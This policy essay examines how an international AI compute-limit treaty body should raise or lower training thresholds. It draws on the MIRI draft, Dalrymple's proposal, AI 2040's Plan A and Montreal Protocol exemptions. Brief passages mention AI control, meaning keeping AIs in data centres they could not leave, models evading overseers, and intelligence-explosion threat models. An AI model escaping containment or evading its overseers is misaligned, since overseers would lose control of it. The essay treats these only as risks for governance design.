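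Erben and colleagues assumed that training compute was growing faster than algorithmic efficiency. They warned that the EU's threshold might have to come down if the reverse became true, and Kaplan's later account of algorithmic progress at Anthropic suggests that this may have happened. A body that can move a limit only one way depends on its founders having predicted such trends correctly. But this argument for flexibility is stronger for the EU's threshold than for a ban, because a treaty meant to hold capability constant always needs a lower limit when algorithms improve.

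The EU also limits the Commission's power in ways a treaty could copy. Under *Chapter XI* of the Act, the power lasts five years from August 2024 and then renews automatically unless the European Parliament or the Council, which represents the member governments, objects. Either institution can also block an individual change. A treaty could give a body authority to raise and lower limits for five years at a time, and let the states withdraw that authority if the body used it badly.

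A defender of lower-only authority can reply that mistakes are easier to correct under the EU's rules than under a treaty that bans training above a compute limit. If the Commission sets its threshold too high, some models escape the extra duties, but it can still impose them by designating a dangerous model individually or lowering the threshold again. If a treaty body raises its limit too far, a developer may train a model that nobody can recall.

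### Why a body that cannot undo a cut may not make it

The main argument for two-way authority is that it makes a body more willing to lower the limit. Suppose early test results suggest that models trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP can help an amateur make a biological weapon, but the evidence is weak and a better study will take two years. The body can more easily justify lowering the limit now if it can restore it after the study. Otherwise, it may wait for the study and leave the world exposed in the meantime.

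A simple model shows how large this effect could be. Let p be the probability that the danger is real, and B the benefit of cutting the limit if it is. If the danger is not real, the cut costs c a year in lost uses of AI until somebody reverses it T years later. The expected value of cutting is

pB − (1 − p)cT.

Cutting pays when this is positive, which is when p exceeds

p* = cT / (B + cT).

The longer a mistake lasts, the more certain the body must be before it acts. The table gives p* for a yearly cost of 1 and two values of B. The numbers are illustrative because nobody has measured these costs and benefits.

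| Years a mistaken cut lasts (T) | p* if B = 100 | p* if B = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.0% | 0.2% |
| 5 | 4.8% | 0.5% |
| 10 | 9.1% | 1.0% |
| 30 | 23.1% | 2.9% |

With B at 100, a body that thought the danger 10% likely would cut the limit if it could undo a mistake after two years, but not if the mistake would last 30 years. A lower-only rule could therefore produce a higher limit than a two-way rule would, at least while the evidence is uncertain.

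How long a mistake lasts under a lower-only rule depends on the amendment procedure. Under the MIRI draft, the United States and China could restore the limit as soon as they agreed, so T might be only two or three years and the body would have little reason to hesitate to lower the limit. If the book's draft had a lower-only rule, any party could block the amendment, so T could realistically be 30 years.

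Supporters of a lower-only rule have several replies, the most direct being that B may be enormous. If the danger is human extinction, a value of 1,000 or even 10,000 may be more appropriate than 100, and at 10,000 the body should act on a probability of 0.3% even if a mistake lasts 30 years. The arithmetic is right, but council officials may not reason this way. They would answer to governments that feel the harm of a mistaken cut every year and might never find out that a justified cut had prevented a disaster.

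Another answer is to make uncertain cuts temporary. The treaty could let the body lower the limit for two years, after which the old limit would return unless the body renewed the cut. That would reduce T to two without letting the body raise the limit above the one the states had agreed. It concedes part of the case for two-way authority, since the limit would rise again without a new decision by the states. Cuts that only offset better algorithms could follow a fixed schedule, so hesitation would affect only the cuts that respond to new dangers.

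A body that can undo cuts may also undo a justified one. Suppose there is a 50% chance that lobbying makes a two-way body reverse a justified cut before it does any good. With B at 100, a cut that can be reversed after two years is then worth 50p − 2(1 − p), and one that lasts 30 years if mistaken is worth 100p − 30(1 − p). The reversible cut is worth more only if the danger is less than about 36% likely, so two-way authority is most useful when the warning is weak.

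A body may have reason to hesitate before lowering a limit even if it can raise it again. Although the Commission could reverse a cut to the EU's threshold, Erben and colleagues advised the EU to lower it only as a last resort, because a lower threshold could bring many older models under the rules. A treaty body might likewise face resistance from developers with runs already under way. The power to raise the limit again would not remove that resistance, but it might soften it if developers believed the body would correct a mistake.

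### The benefits that a strict limit gives up

If the first limit is deliberately strict, as MIRI's is, later research may well show that larger runs are acceptable. A body that can move the limit both ways could then let people benefit from those runs without waiting for an amendment. Erben and colleagues recommend the same approach for the EU, where repeated findings of minimal risk would be a sign that the threshold should go up.

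The value of this flexibility depends on how strict the limit is. A needless delay in raising the limit would affect many more scientific and commercial projects under the 10^24 FLOP limit than under Aguirre's cap of 10^27 FLOP, which would still let developers train much larger models.

A body that can only lower the limit can still loosen it in effect by leaving the number unchanged while algorithms improve. This lets it pass on some of the benefits of better safety research. But the book's draft also restricts research on better algorithms, and the more effective that restriction is, the less an unchanged limit loosens. The case for letting the body also raise limits is therefore strongest for a treaty that has stopped algorithmic progress.

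A lower-only advocate could add that many benefits do not depend on larger training runs, since people could keep using existing models and finding new applications for them. Governments would also still decide whether to accept the remaining risk, and they have to answer for that decision. These points make waiting less harmful, but they do little for a patient whose treatment depends on a model that the limit forbids.

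### Keeping states in the treaty

In *The Optimal Design of International Trade Institutions* (2001), B. Peter Rosendorff and Helen Milner modelled two governments that agree to keep tariffs low but cannot predict how strongly their own industries will demand protection later. Without an escape clause, a government under unusually strong pressure breaks the agreement, and cooperation may collapse. An escape clause lets the government raise its tariff temporarily, accept a penalty and then return to the agreement. The penalty has to be high enough to prevent routine use, but low enough that governments would rather use the clause than cheat. Governments are also more willing to sign an agreement if they know it has an escape clause.

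A compute treaty might face similar pressures. During a pandemic, for example, a government might want to train a large biological model to speed up vaccine research. If it had no legal way to do this, it might withdraw from the treaty or train the model in secret. An escape clause could let it go ahead on conditions such as accepting extra inspectors, giving up an equal amount of compute elsewhere and sharing the results.

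The comparison with trade has two weaknesses. A government can compensate foreign exporters for sales lost to a temporary tariff, but no payment could make up for a model that escaped human control. Rosendorff and Milner's theory also concerns a single government that suspends its obligation for a time, which is closer to an exemption than to a higher limit for everyone. Their argument therefore supports some form of legal relief for states under pressure, but it does not show that a treaty body should be able to raise the general limit.

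Barbara Koremenos examined a different kind of flexibility in *Loosening the Ties that Bind* (2001). States may expect to gain from an agreement overall but not know how the gains will be divided, so a permanent agreement could leave one of them with a bad bargain. They can reduce this risk by signing for a limited period, learning how the agreement works and then renegotiating. This is worthwhile if the uncertainty is large enough to justify a second negotiation.

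Koremenos applied the theory to the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, under which most members gave up the right to nuclear weapons. West Germany and Italy did not want to accept that restriction indefinitely before they knew how it would affect their security and civil nuclear industries. The negotiators settled on an initial period of 25 years. The treaty took effect in 1970. *A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations* notes that members extended the Non-Proliferation Treaty indefinitely in 1995.

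This precedent only partly supports the two-way case. It suggests that states will accept a strict rule more readily if they expect a chance to reconsider it. But the states themselves reconsidered the treaty, and they chose to make it permanent. A lower-only treaty could provide the same reassurance by setting a date for renegotiation, without letting its treaty body raise the limit before then.

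The book's draft instead has unlimited duration, with a review conference every three years, and tries to keep members in by making it hard to leave. A withdrawing state must give 12 months' notice and, under supervision, hand over or disable every chip cluster larger than 16 H100s. A state that complied could not quickly train a larger model after leaving, so its threat to leave would carry less weight. But a powerful state might refuse to comply, and a cautious one might not sign a treaty with these terms unless it expected the limit to be adjustable.

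Two-way authority could also deter some states from joining. A government that joined because it feared superintelligence could be outvoted on a higher limit. It could keep a stricter limit at home, as Miotti and Wasil's draft explicitly allows, but that would not protect its people from a dangerous model trained abroad. Such a government might want a veto over increases before it signed, while a government worried about losing medical or economic benefits might refuse to sign if others had that veto.

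## The case for making limits easy to lower and hard to raise

A treaty body will cut a compute limit more readily if it can restore the limit after a false alarm, but the same power could let it raise a limit too soon. An asymmetric procedure requires more votes, evidence or time to raise a limit than to lower it, which is meant to prevent hasty raises while keeping the body willing to cut.

### What a higher hurdle buys

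Suppose nine experts vote on each change to a limit, and each expert independently misjudges the danger 30% of the time. The number of votes a change needs then determines which mistakes the panel makes.

| Votes needed out of nine | Chance of approving a mistaken change | Chance of rejecting a justified change |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 53.7% | 0.4% |
| 5 | 9.9% | 9.9% |
| 7 | 0.4% | 53.7% |

A treaty could require seven votes to raise a limit and three to lower it. The panel would then make many needless cuts but very few premature raises, which is a good tradeoff if needless cuts can be reversed without much harm. The seven-vote rule matters more if developers can request a raise every year. If larger runs stayed unsafe for 20 years and the panel held a new vote each year, the chance of at least one unsafe raise would be 88% with a five-vote rule and 8% with a seven-vote rule. A real panel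 would benefit less from the seven-vote rule, because experts read the same studies and tend to make the same mistakes.

A flaw in the simple version is that undoing a needless cut counts as a raise and would need seven votes. Drafters could require fewer votes to restore a recent limit than to exceed it. The lower threshold should expire after about a year, or adjust for gains in algorithmic efficiency since the cut.

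### Thirty days under the MIRI draft

The MIRI draft makes it easy to lower a limit temporarily. The Director-General, who heads the technical body, may change a threshold immediately if waiting would pose a security risk. The change lasts thirty days, after which it needs the approval of the Executive Council, where the United States and China each have a veto.

Article XIII lets the technical body test models that developers have trained legally, to see whether the thresholds need revising. If models trained with 5 × 10^23 FLOP began to show dangerous abilities, the Director-General could lower the ban line from 10^24 to 10^23 FLOP the same day. If China then refused to approve the change, the line would go back to 10^24 on day 31. A developer who had planned a run between the two limits would have lost a month.

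In their notes on the revision process, Scher and colleagues argue that requiring consensus protects the agreement from short-term pressure to relax its limits. The rule does prevent either power from raising a limit alone, but it also lets either power end an emergency cut by withholding approval. As algorithms improve, the same amount of compute can train stronger models, so a company that wanted to train them could persuade one government to refuse a cut instead of persuading two to raise the limit.

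Article IV partly makes up for this by requiring both an American and a Chinese inspector to approve any run above 10^22 FLOP in writing before it starts. If a Chinese veto restored the higher limit, the United States could still block runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP one at a time. China could retaliate by blocking American runs, so the dispute might stop a lot of harmless work along with the dangerous runs. The inspectors could not block runs below 10^22 FLOP.

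The emergency power could also be used to raise a threshold, because it covers any change and not just cuts. A Director-General who thought a pandemic required a larger biological model could raise the limit to 10^25 FLOP. About 3,900 H100s at full speed could finish a run of that size within thirty days. The raise would then lapse, but the model would still exist. Drafters could prevent this by restricting the emergency power to cuts.

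They could also let an emergency cut stand until the council votes to lift it. But one official could then impose a restriction that a single government could keep in place indefinitely, and Scher and colleagues themselves worry about overzealous people imposing misguided restrictions. A one-year cut might be a reasonable compromise, since it would give the technical body time to test more models before the council had to decide.

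### Why the deadlock default matters more than the voting rule

The deadlock default is the limit that applies when the body cannot agree. Under the MIRI draft, this default is the old limit, even after an emergency cut.

Suppose a council deadlocks over 60 of every 100 cuts that its technical staff propose. A voting rule that resolved a third of those deadlocks would change at most 20 outcomes, while making the lower limit the default would change all 60. The default also affects bargaining, because a government that is content with what happens in a deadlock has little reason to compromise. If the old limit returns after thirty days, a government that opposes the cut only has to wait, but if the cut stands, that government has to offer something to get it lifted.

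The UN Security Council has used a default of this kind. In July 2015 it adopted Resolution 2231, which endorsed a nuclear deal with Iran and provided for lifting earlier UN sanctions. Ordinarily, Russia or China could have vetoed any attempt to restore them, so the resolution included a "snapback". If a government in the deal reported that Iran was seriously failing to meet its commitments, the council had thirty days to pass a resolution continuing the relief. Otherwise the sanctions came back, so a permanent member could restore them by vetoing that resolution.

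France, Germany and the United Kingdom triggered the snapback in late August 2025. South Korea, which held the council's presidency in September, put forward the required draft. Its single operative paragraph dealt with the earlier sanctions resolutions, according to Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025). Mishra (2025) reported for UN News that the draft got four of the nine votes it needed on 19 September, from Russia, China, Algeria and Pakistan. Nine members voted against it and two abstained. Axios' *UN Security Council moves to impose "snapback" sanctions on Iran* (2025) describes the American, British and French votes as effectively a veto, although the draft had too little support to pass anyway. A week later the council voted on a Russian and Chinese proposal to delay the sanctions by six months, according to CFR's *Sanctions Snapback on Iran*, but the sanctions returned on 28 September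 without a fresh vote, as Iran International reported.

A year later, the default in the same council worked against the sanctions. The restored measures included an independent panel of experts to monitor the sanctions. Nichols (2026) reports in *Russia, China end mandate for independent monitoring of UN sanctions on Iran* that the panel never got its members, because the council had to appoint them by consensus and could not agree. On 17 September 2026, eleven of the fifteen council members voted to extend the panel's mandate, but Russia and China vetoed the extension. Monitoring ended because the mandate needed a new vote to continue, the same requirement that had ended sanctions relief in 2025. An emergency cut under the MIRI draft would also need a new vote to continue.

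A default like the snapback can settle what the rules are without making a great power follow them. Russia maintains that Resolution 2231 expired on 18 October 2025 and that the matter is closed, according to Anadolu Agency's *Russia, China veto UN Security Council Iran sanctions panel in contentious session* (2026). This problem would be worse in a compute treaty because the United States or China would have to obey a limit it had opposed, whereas Iran had no vote in the council.

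A compute treaty would also need to set in advance how far the limit falls. The Security Council could restore sanctions it had written years before, but a lower compute limit may never have been in force. The treaty could use a formula, such as dividing the limit by the efficiency gain that the technical body has measured. Requiring that measurement before anyone could trigger the rule would also make it harder for a trailing state to use the rule just to slow down a rival.

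### Dalrymple's daily increases

David Dalrymple (davidad), an AI safety researcher, has proposed two thresholds that would rise slightly every calendar day on a published schedule. Inspectors would oversee any run above the lower "Frontier threshold" while it was under way, and runs above the higher "Horizon threshold" would normally be illegal. The thresholds would rise gradually because a pause that ended all at once could bring a sudden jump in capabilities. If a discovery made training more efficient, a neutral international board of experts could lower the thresholds by a formal but very rapid vote.

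A developer could exceed the Horizon threshold only if it convinced a supermajority of the board that its safety measures were adequate and representatives of all the parties to the agreement consented. Dalrymple would count all the computation behind a run, including what was used to train the base model and any models that generated training data, which would make it harder to loosen the limits through accounting.

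Dalrymple does not specify the daily rate, and small differences in it compound into large ones. A rise of 0.1% a day increases the limit by 44% in a year and about 38-fold in ten years. A rise of 0.3% a day triples the limit in a year and multiplies it about 56,000 times in ten years.

The proposal makes it hard to raise a limit faster than scheduled, but scheduled raises need no vote. If the board cannot agree on a cut, the limit keeps rising and developers also keep the gain in efficiency. Much therefore depends on who appoints the board. If governments had to choose its members by consensus, as with the Iran panel, a single government could leave the board empty, and the limits would rise every day with nobody able to lower them.

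### Plan A's negotiated increases

In July 2026, the forecasting group AI Futures Project published *AI 2040* (2026), whose scenario, Plan A, also includes planned increases. The group recommends Plan A as "the least bad plan we currently know of". In it, the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Axios' *First look* (2026) quotes the group's call for a "verified slowdown" in which several companies in several countries scale up slowly.

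In *Introducing Plan A* (2026), Scott Alexander, who contributed some of the writing, explains the increases. From the early 2030s, the two countries raise a ceiling on AI capabilities together, at the same rate. They pause in the mid-2030s, when AIs are about as capable as the most gifted humans, and use those AIs to work on alignment, the problem of giving AI systems the aims their developers intend. The safety case for this stage rests mainly on control, which means keeping the AIs in secured data centres they could not leave even if they tried.

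Plan A also caps hardware. According to passages quoted in *Plan A by AI 2040* (2026), a LessWrong review, it limits the growth of compute and robot production to fourfold a year. Under this cap-and-trade system, companies need permits, which have a market price because their supply is limited. The American cap for 2032 is 5 billion H100-equivalents. The reviewer expects the robot caps to be the hardest part of the deal to negotiate, since a cap per person would favour the United States and a cap based on existing numbers would favour China. A cap on total hardware does not limit how much of it a developer may use for one training run, so it cannot replace a limit on runs.

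Plan A has no voting rule for disputes between the United States and China. The critical essay *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) quotes an example set in 2031, in which a Chinese company makes progress on models that keep learning after release. American regulators want to ban the method because it undermines their safety cases, which depend on studying a model before anyone uses it. Chinese regulators think the method is fine. The American president and Xi Jinping bargain and threaten until Xi agrees to a ban in both countries. In general, the scenario bans practices that a majority of nations, "weighted by bargaining clout", consider unsafe.

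The essay objects that countries would hesitate to sign a deal with so little procedure, especially since the last resort is for each power to destroy the other's AI chips and lose its own. One of the people behind Plan A replied that the team had debated how much structure to add. They thought handling disputes case by case would still be much better than the current situation, and they invited proposals for a better system.

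This arrangement makes the capability ceiling hard to raise because both powers must agree. But banning a dangerous method also requires both to agree, so in the 2031 example, the method seems to stay legal until Xi relents.

### One discovery under three designs

Suppose researchers find a training method that cuts the compute needed by a factor of seven, about as large a gain as the transformer brought. The United States wants to lower the limits by the same factor, which under the MIRI draft would reduce the ban threshold to 1.4 × 10^23 FLOP and the monitoring threshold to 1.4 × 10^21 FLOP. China thinks the resulting models are harmless and wants to leave the limits alone.

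In the MIRI draft, the Director-General could make both cuts immediately, and China could end them after thirty days. The restored limits would do less harm above the monitoring line, because runs there may use only methods on the approved list and the United States could veto adding the new one. The danger would be below 10^22 FLOP, where nobody checks the method. With 16 H100s, the largest cluster the draft leaves unmonitored, a developer could get the results of a 7 × 10^22 FLOP run in about a week without asking anyone.

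Under Dalrymple's proposal, neither government could veto the cut, and the board might lower both thresholds sevenfold within days. If the board split and rejected the cut, developers would immediately gain what five years of scheduled increases at 0.1% a day would give them.

Plan A would instead limit capabilities, so the discovery would not formally loosen its ceiling. But regulators would have to predict what a model could do before a developer trained it, which MIRI considers impossible to do reliably. The two governments would have to bargain over the method itself. One possible compromise would be to stop adding hardware for 17 months, because a sevenfold efficiency gain equals about 17 months of hardware growth at fourfold a year.

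| Design | Who can act at once | What applies if the two powers cannot agree |
|---|---|---|
| MIRI draft | The Director-General, for thirty days | The old limits return, but the new method stays off the approved list |
| Dalrymple | The expert board | The board's decision; if it rejects the cut, the limits keep rising |
| Plan A | Both governments together | The method probably stays legal under the existing capability ceiling |
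| A snapback rule | The technical body, by certifying the gain | The limits fall sevenfold |

The snapback rule in the last row would make a lower compute limit the general default, which none of the three proposals does. China would then need American consent to restore the old limits, and the United States might ask for concessions unrelated to safety. A treaty could reduce this problem by setting a date for new tests and requiring both governments to vote again after seeing the results.

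### If safety research falls behind the schedule

Publishing a schedule of increases means assuming that safety research will keep pace with it. Dalrymple's board could lower the thresholds to account for better algorithms, but the proposal does not list bad news about safety as a reason to do so. If tests showed that new models could evade their overseers, inspectors could pause individual runs, but the thresholds would keep rising. The board would also need the power to stop the schedule on safety grounds.

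Planned growth in hardware would also make a collapse of the deal more dangerous. Forethought, a research organisation, argues in *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder* (2026) that total compute would grow about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040, while the deal held software back. By the AI Futures Project's own estimate, each tenfold increase in compute makes an intelligence explosion, in which AIs rapidly build better AIs, about five times faster. The explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster if the deal collapsed in 2033, and about 600 times faster if it collapsed in 2040. Threatening to destroy a cheater's chips might not prevent this. Forethought doubts that a government would carry out the threat if it expected to lose its own data centres in return.

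Supporters of planned increases think waiting is also dangerous. Alexander points out that arms control agreements often fall apart within a few decades. The AI Futures Project estimates that a country could hide about 1.5% of its chips and use them to build a dangerous AI in somewhat more than a decade. The LessWrong review adds that the speed of an intelligence explosion may matter less than how much researchers know about alignment when it starts, and this knowledge should grow while the deal lasts.

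These are good reasons to use the time well, but they do not show that safety research will be ready by a particular date. Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the AI Futures Project and helped write Plan A, puts the chance of total catastrophe at roughly 15% even if the plan goes ahead, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview with him. A treaty could keep the planned dates without assuming that the research will be ready by then. The body would vote on each planned increase, and the old limit would stay in force if the vote failed.

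### If nobody ever uses the route up

A hard procedure for raising limits may prove impossible to complete. A state that trails in AI might veto every increase to hold back the leader. Even without a veto, a supermajority requirement can block change, as with the three-quarters vote needed to lift the whaling ban. If limits cannot be raised in practice, the treaty works like one that only allows lowering them, and the body has the same reason to hesitate before lowering a limit.

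How serious this is depends on why members vote no. In the example of the nine experts, a seven-vote rule rejects a safe raise slightly more than half the time. If each expert made a new, independent judgement each year, a safe raise would still pass after about two years on average, but it would never pass if three of them refused every year for the same reason.

Supporters of making limits hard to raise can accept some of this drawback. MIRI intends its conditions for ending the halt to be demanding, so a long series of refusals might mean only that nobody has met them. A rigid limit may also be much better than none. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* (2026), a post from the scenario's team, gives a 20% chance of a great future without a slowdown, 50% with ten years of harsh compute caps that make no exception for safety research, and 95% with a well-executed Plan A. These are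 personal estimates, and people who expect less danger from AI would put the chance without a slowdown much higher. But the estimates suggest that even those who want planned increases would prefer a limit that never rises to no limit at all.

Drafters could make deadlock over raising limits less likely by requiring any state that vetoes an increase to name the risk it fears and a test for that risk. The technical body would run the test, and if the model passed, the state would need new evidence to veto the same increase again. A government that only wanted to hold back a rival could still choose a very difficult test, but it could not keep refusing indefinitely without giving a reason.

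## Exemptions under the Montreal Protocol and in AI halt drafts

A treaty body can exempt particular uses without changing its limit. The members of the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty against chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, have nearly forty years of experience changing limits and thirty granting exemptions. The AI drafts cover exemptions in only a few lines and omit matters that the ozone rules address.

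### How the parties adjust their limits

The Protocol caps each country's yearly production and consumption of the chemicals it controls, usually as a percentage of what the country produced or consumed in an earlier year. Article 2(9) lets the parties change these caps without ratifying the treaty again. Its current text, in the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2*, allows them to decide on "further adjustments and reductions of production or consumption".

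A proposal must reach the parties six months before they meet, and they must first try to agree by consensus. If they cannot, the proposal passes with the votes of two thirds of the parties present and voting, including majorities of both the developing countries and the rest. The decision binds every party, even those that voted against it. It normally takes effect six months after formal notice.

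The Montreal Protocol has 198 parties, 147 of them developing countries, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Information provided by parties in accordance with Articles 7 and 9* (2026). If all of them voted, a change would need 132 votes, including at least 74 from developing countries and 26 from the other 51. No single government could block it, whereas either the United States or China could block a change under the MIRI draft.

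Article 2(9) appears to permit loosening limits. The word "adjustments" would add nothing if it covered only reductions, and nothing in the paragraph requires a change to be a reduction. Since the same vote is enough in either direction, the parties can raise limits as well as lower them.

The original 1987 text had a separate, harder procedure for one kind of loosening. It scheduled a 50% cut in chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators and aerosol cans, to begin in July 1998. The first version of the Ozone Secretariat's *Article 2* let the parties cancel that cut only by a two-thirds vote of countries that together accounted for two thirds of consumption, while an ordinary adjustment needed a two-thirds vote of countries with only half of consumption. This was an early asymmetric procedure, because countries with just over a third of consumption could protect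 the scheduled cut. The parties never cancelled the cut, and instead replaced it with a complete phase-out.

### Mostly tightening, with an exception in 2018

The parties adopted their first adjustments in 1990 and their most recent in 2018, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Adjustments to the Montreal Protocol*. In 1992 they brought the end of CFC production in developed countries forward to 1996. In 1995 they tightened the cap on hydrochlorofluorocarbons (HCFCs), the less harmful chemicals that replaced many CFCs, by cutting one figure in its formula from 3.1% to 2.8%. In 2007 they sped up the phase-out of HCFCs, as the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XIX/6* sets out.

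The 2018 adjustment, by contrast, widened an exemption. Developed countries were due to stop producing and consuming HCFCs in 2020, except for a small allowance for servicing existing refrigerators and air conditioners. The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel (TEAP), a group of outside experts, had found that a few other uses would still need HCFCs. The United Nations' *Adoption of Adjustments* (2018) records that the parties responded by extending the allowance to the servicing of existing fire-protection equipment, solvents for making rocket engines and aerosols for treating burns. They also made matching changes for developing countries from 2030.

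These additions did not raise the allowance, which the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXX/2* puts at 0.5%, so the new uses had to share it with the old one. But the parties also gave themselves the power to permit any further amount of HCFCs "necessary to satisfy uses agreed by them to be essential", with no numerical ceiling. The loosening was small, but it confirms that the parties can use Article 2(9) to relax limits as well as tighten them.

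This record gives some support to two-way authority, because the parties had the power from the start to loosen their limits and mostly tightened them. It is weaker evidence about AI, because new findings about the ozone layer and the arrival of substitutes both favoured stricter limits, so the parties seldom faced a strong case for raising them. A body in charge of a compute limit would face such a case whenever safety research went well.

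### How a use becomes essential

The 1992 adjustments that set the 1996 phase-out date also opened the way to exemptions, according to TEAP's *Handbook on Essential Use Nominations* (2005). The parties adopted a test at the same meeting. Under the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IV/25*, a use is essential only if it meets both of these conditions:

- Society needs it for health or safety, or cannot function properly without it. This can include cultural and intellectual needs.
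- No alternative is available that is technically and economically feasible and acceptable for health and the environment.

Even when a use passes the test, more of the chemical may be made only if users have taken every economically feasible step to reduce the amount they need and the amount that escapes. Existing and recycled stocks must also be too small or too low in quality.

The procedure has four steps:

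1. A government nominates the use at least nine months before the parties meet, or six months for halons, which are chemicals for fighting fires.
2. TEAP and its specialist committee examine the nomination. They recommend a quantity and a duration, look for existing stocks, and say what would bring in alternatives sooner. Their report is due three months before the meeting.
3. A working group open to all parties considers the report and makes its own recommendation.
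4. The parties decide whether to grant the exemption, and for how many tonnes in which year.

TEAP must also identify uses that no longer qualify. Each exemption covers a stated period and lapses unless the parties renew it, so the ban applies if they deadlock. A company that wants to keep using CFCs has to persuade its government to nominate the use, and then persuade the other governments to approve it for each new period.

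The parties refused to exempt some uses. The FDA, the American medicines regulator, noted that they had never exempted CFC nasal steroid sprays, because patients had other products. The parties later decided that a developed country could get no CFCs for any essential use unless it had submitted a plan for ending its own use of CFC inhalers containing salbutamol, a common asthma drug, according to the Ozone Secretariat's record of the decision.

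### CFC inhalers from 1996 to 2015

Asthma inhalers were the main essential use. In the late 1990s manufacturers used some 10,000 tonnes of CFCs a year to make around 500 million inhalers, according to the European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(1998)603* (1998). That is about 20 grams each. A British minister told Parliament that the government assumed all of these CFCs would eventually reach the atmosphere (Hansard, 1997). The parties therefore accepted some damage to the ozone layer to keep inhalers available to patients.

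According to the Ozone Secretariat's *Summary by year of essential use exemptions*, the parties authorised 13,870 tonnes of CFCs for all essential uses in 1996, the first year. The total fell to 6,793 tonnes in 2001, rose to 7,720 in 2004 and fell to 682 in 2009. It rose to 2,488 tonnes in 2010 because the CFC phase-out reached developing countries that year, and their inhaler makers needed exemptions for the first time.

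TEAP (2009) estimated that inhaler makers would need about 2,300 tonnes of CFCs in 2010 and another 3,700 before they stopped using them. The parties later authorised 3,657 tonnes from 2011 to 2015, including small amounts for other uses. A technical panel can evidently forecast demand well when it knows how many patients there are, how much each inhaler needs and which substitutes are close to approval.

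The last inhaler exemption was for 182.61 tonnes of CFCs in China in 2015, according to the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/2*. The only other CFCs the parties authorised for that year were 75 tonnes for the Russian aerospace industry. The exemptions totalled about 101,000 tonnes over twenty years, which is a long time for a temporary measure and as long as the whole halt that *A Narrow Path* proposes.

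### Methyl bromide and a weaker test

Methyl bromide is a pesticide that growers use to fumigate soil and stored crops. Developed countries had to phase it out by 1 January 2005, but the parties had already agreed on a different exemption, for "critical" uses. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision IX/6* (1997) bases this exemption on the needs of the market instead of those of society, so a use can qualify if the nominating government determines that losing methyl bromide would cause "a significant market disruption".

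TEAP reviews the alternatives and the stocks, but the decision does not ask it to review the claim of market disruption, so a government judges that half of its case itself. The alternatives test is also easier to pass because a substitute counts only if it is available to the particular user and suits the crop and local circumstances. The Ozone Secretariat's *Decision Ex.II/1* describes the exemptions as "limited, temporary derogations". In it, the parties acknowledged that feasible alternatives existed for most uses, though not always in the circumstances of a nomination.

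Decision IX/6 is stricter than Decision IV/25 in one respect, because it requires a developed country to show that it has research programmes to develop alternatives and put them into use. Decision IV/25 only provides for TEAP to recommend steps that would make alternatives available.

Sixteen countries received exemptions for 16,050 tonnes of methyl bromide in 2005, according to the Pesticide Action Network, which campaigned against the exemptions. The United States had about 9,500 tonnes, or 59%. In July 2005 the parties backed 13,466 tonnes for 2006, including 8,075 for the United States. *Methyl Bromide and Stratospheric Ozone Depletion* (Morrissey 2006), a report to the US Congress, says that some other governments and environmental groups opposed the exemptions American agribusinesses were seeking.

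Part of the dispute was about stockpiles. Decision IX/6 permits new production only if existing stocks fall short, and American companies still held methyl bromide from before the phase-out. In *Other Regulatory Information*, the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) defended the inventory as a "safety net" for the transition and pointed out that it was shrinking. According to PCT's *EPA Authorizes Critical Uses of Methyl Bromide for 2008*, the agency authorised 4,813.5 tonnes for that year, of which just over 3,000 could come from new production or imports. That left about 1,800 tonnes to come from stocks. An environmental group had challenged the American exemptions, and in 2006 a federal appeals court held that later decisions by the treaty's parties were political commitments, not law that American judges could enforce.

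The exemption was valuable to growers but slow to obtain. A round of applications took up to three years, according to the EPA's *Critical Use Exemption Information*, so a strawberry farmer had to predict well in advance whether an alternative would be ready. Farmers and suppliers who had already switched may have had more reason to complain. They had paid for the change, then had to compete with neighbours who could keep using the old fumigant because the alternatives suited them less well. An exemption based on market disruption can therefore reward those who prepared least.

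Even so, the amounts fell quickly. The table compares them with the CFC exemptions, counting from the first year of each.

| Years since the first exemption | CFCs, all parties (tonnes) | Share of first year | Methyl bromide, United States (tonnes) | Share of first year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 13,870 (1996) | 100% | 9,500 (2005) | 100% |
| 3 | 9,882 (1999) | 71% | 4,814 (2008) | 51% |
| 11 | 1,928 (2007) | 14% | 235 (2016) | 2% |

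The 2016 figure for methyl bromide comes from the Ozone Secretariat's *Decision XXVI/6*. By 2025 only Canada had a critical-use exemption, for 2.85 tonnes. The comparison is rough because it involves one country and the whole treaty, and a pesticide and a medicine. But it suggests that the weaker test mainly affected how much the parties allowed at the start. Governments still had to submit new nominations, and other parties could press them each time to ask for less.

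Methyl bromide also has an exemption that needs no such renewal. Quarantine and pre-shipment use, which means killing pests in goods that cross borders, does not count toward the limits. In 2024, 39 parties reported using about 8,000 tonnes in this way, according to the Ozone Secretariat. That is nearly as much as the whole American critical-use exemption for 2006. The use may have continued because quarantine services have fewer alternatives than strawberry growers do, and not because the exemption has no expiry date. Still, no government has to justify this use to the other parties every year, and it has lasted two decades past the phase-out date for other uses.

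### What the AI carve-outs leave out

*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which accompanies *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, suggests the same carve-outs as the MIRI draft, for safety evaluations, self-driving vehicles and medical technology. A carve-out needs a two-thirds vote of the council and can either permit training runs above 10^24 FLOP under the agency's oversight or create a presumption of approval for runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP.

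| | Essential use | Critical use | Carve-out in the book's draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Need | Health, safety or the functioning of society | Significant market disruption, as judged by the nominating state | No test |
| Alternatives | None feasible and acceptable | None feasible for that user and crop | No test |
| Existing stocks | Must fall short | Must fall short | No test |
| Amount | A stated number of tonnes | A stated number of tonnes | No upper limit |
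| Safety | Users must minimise emissions | Users must minimise emissions | Director-General must consider the activity safe |
| Expiry | End of the stated period | End of the stated period | None |

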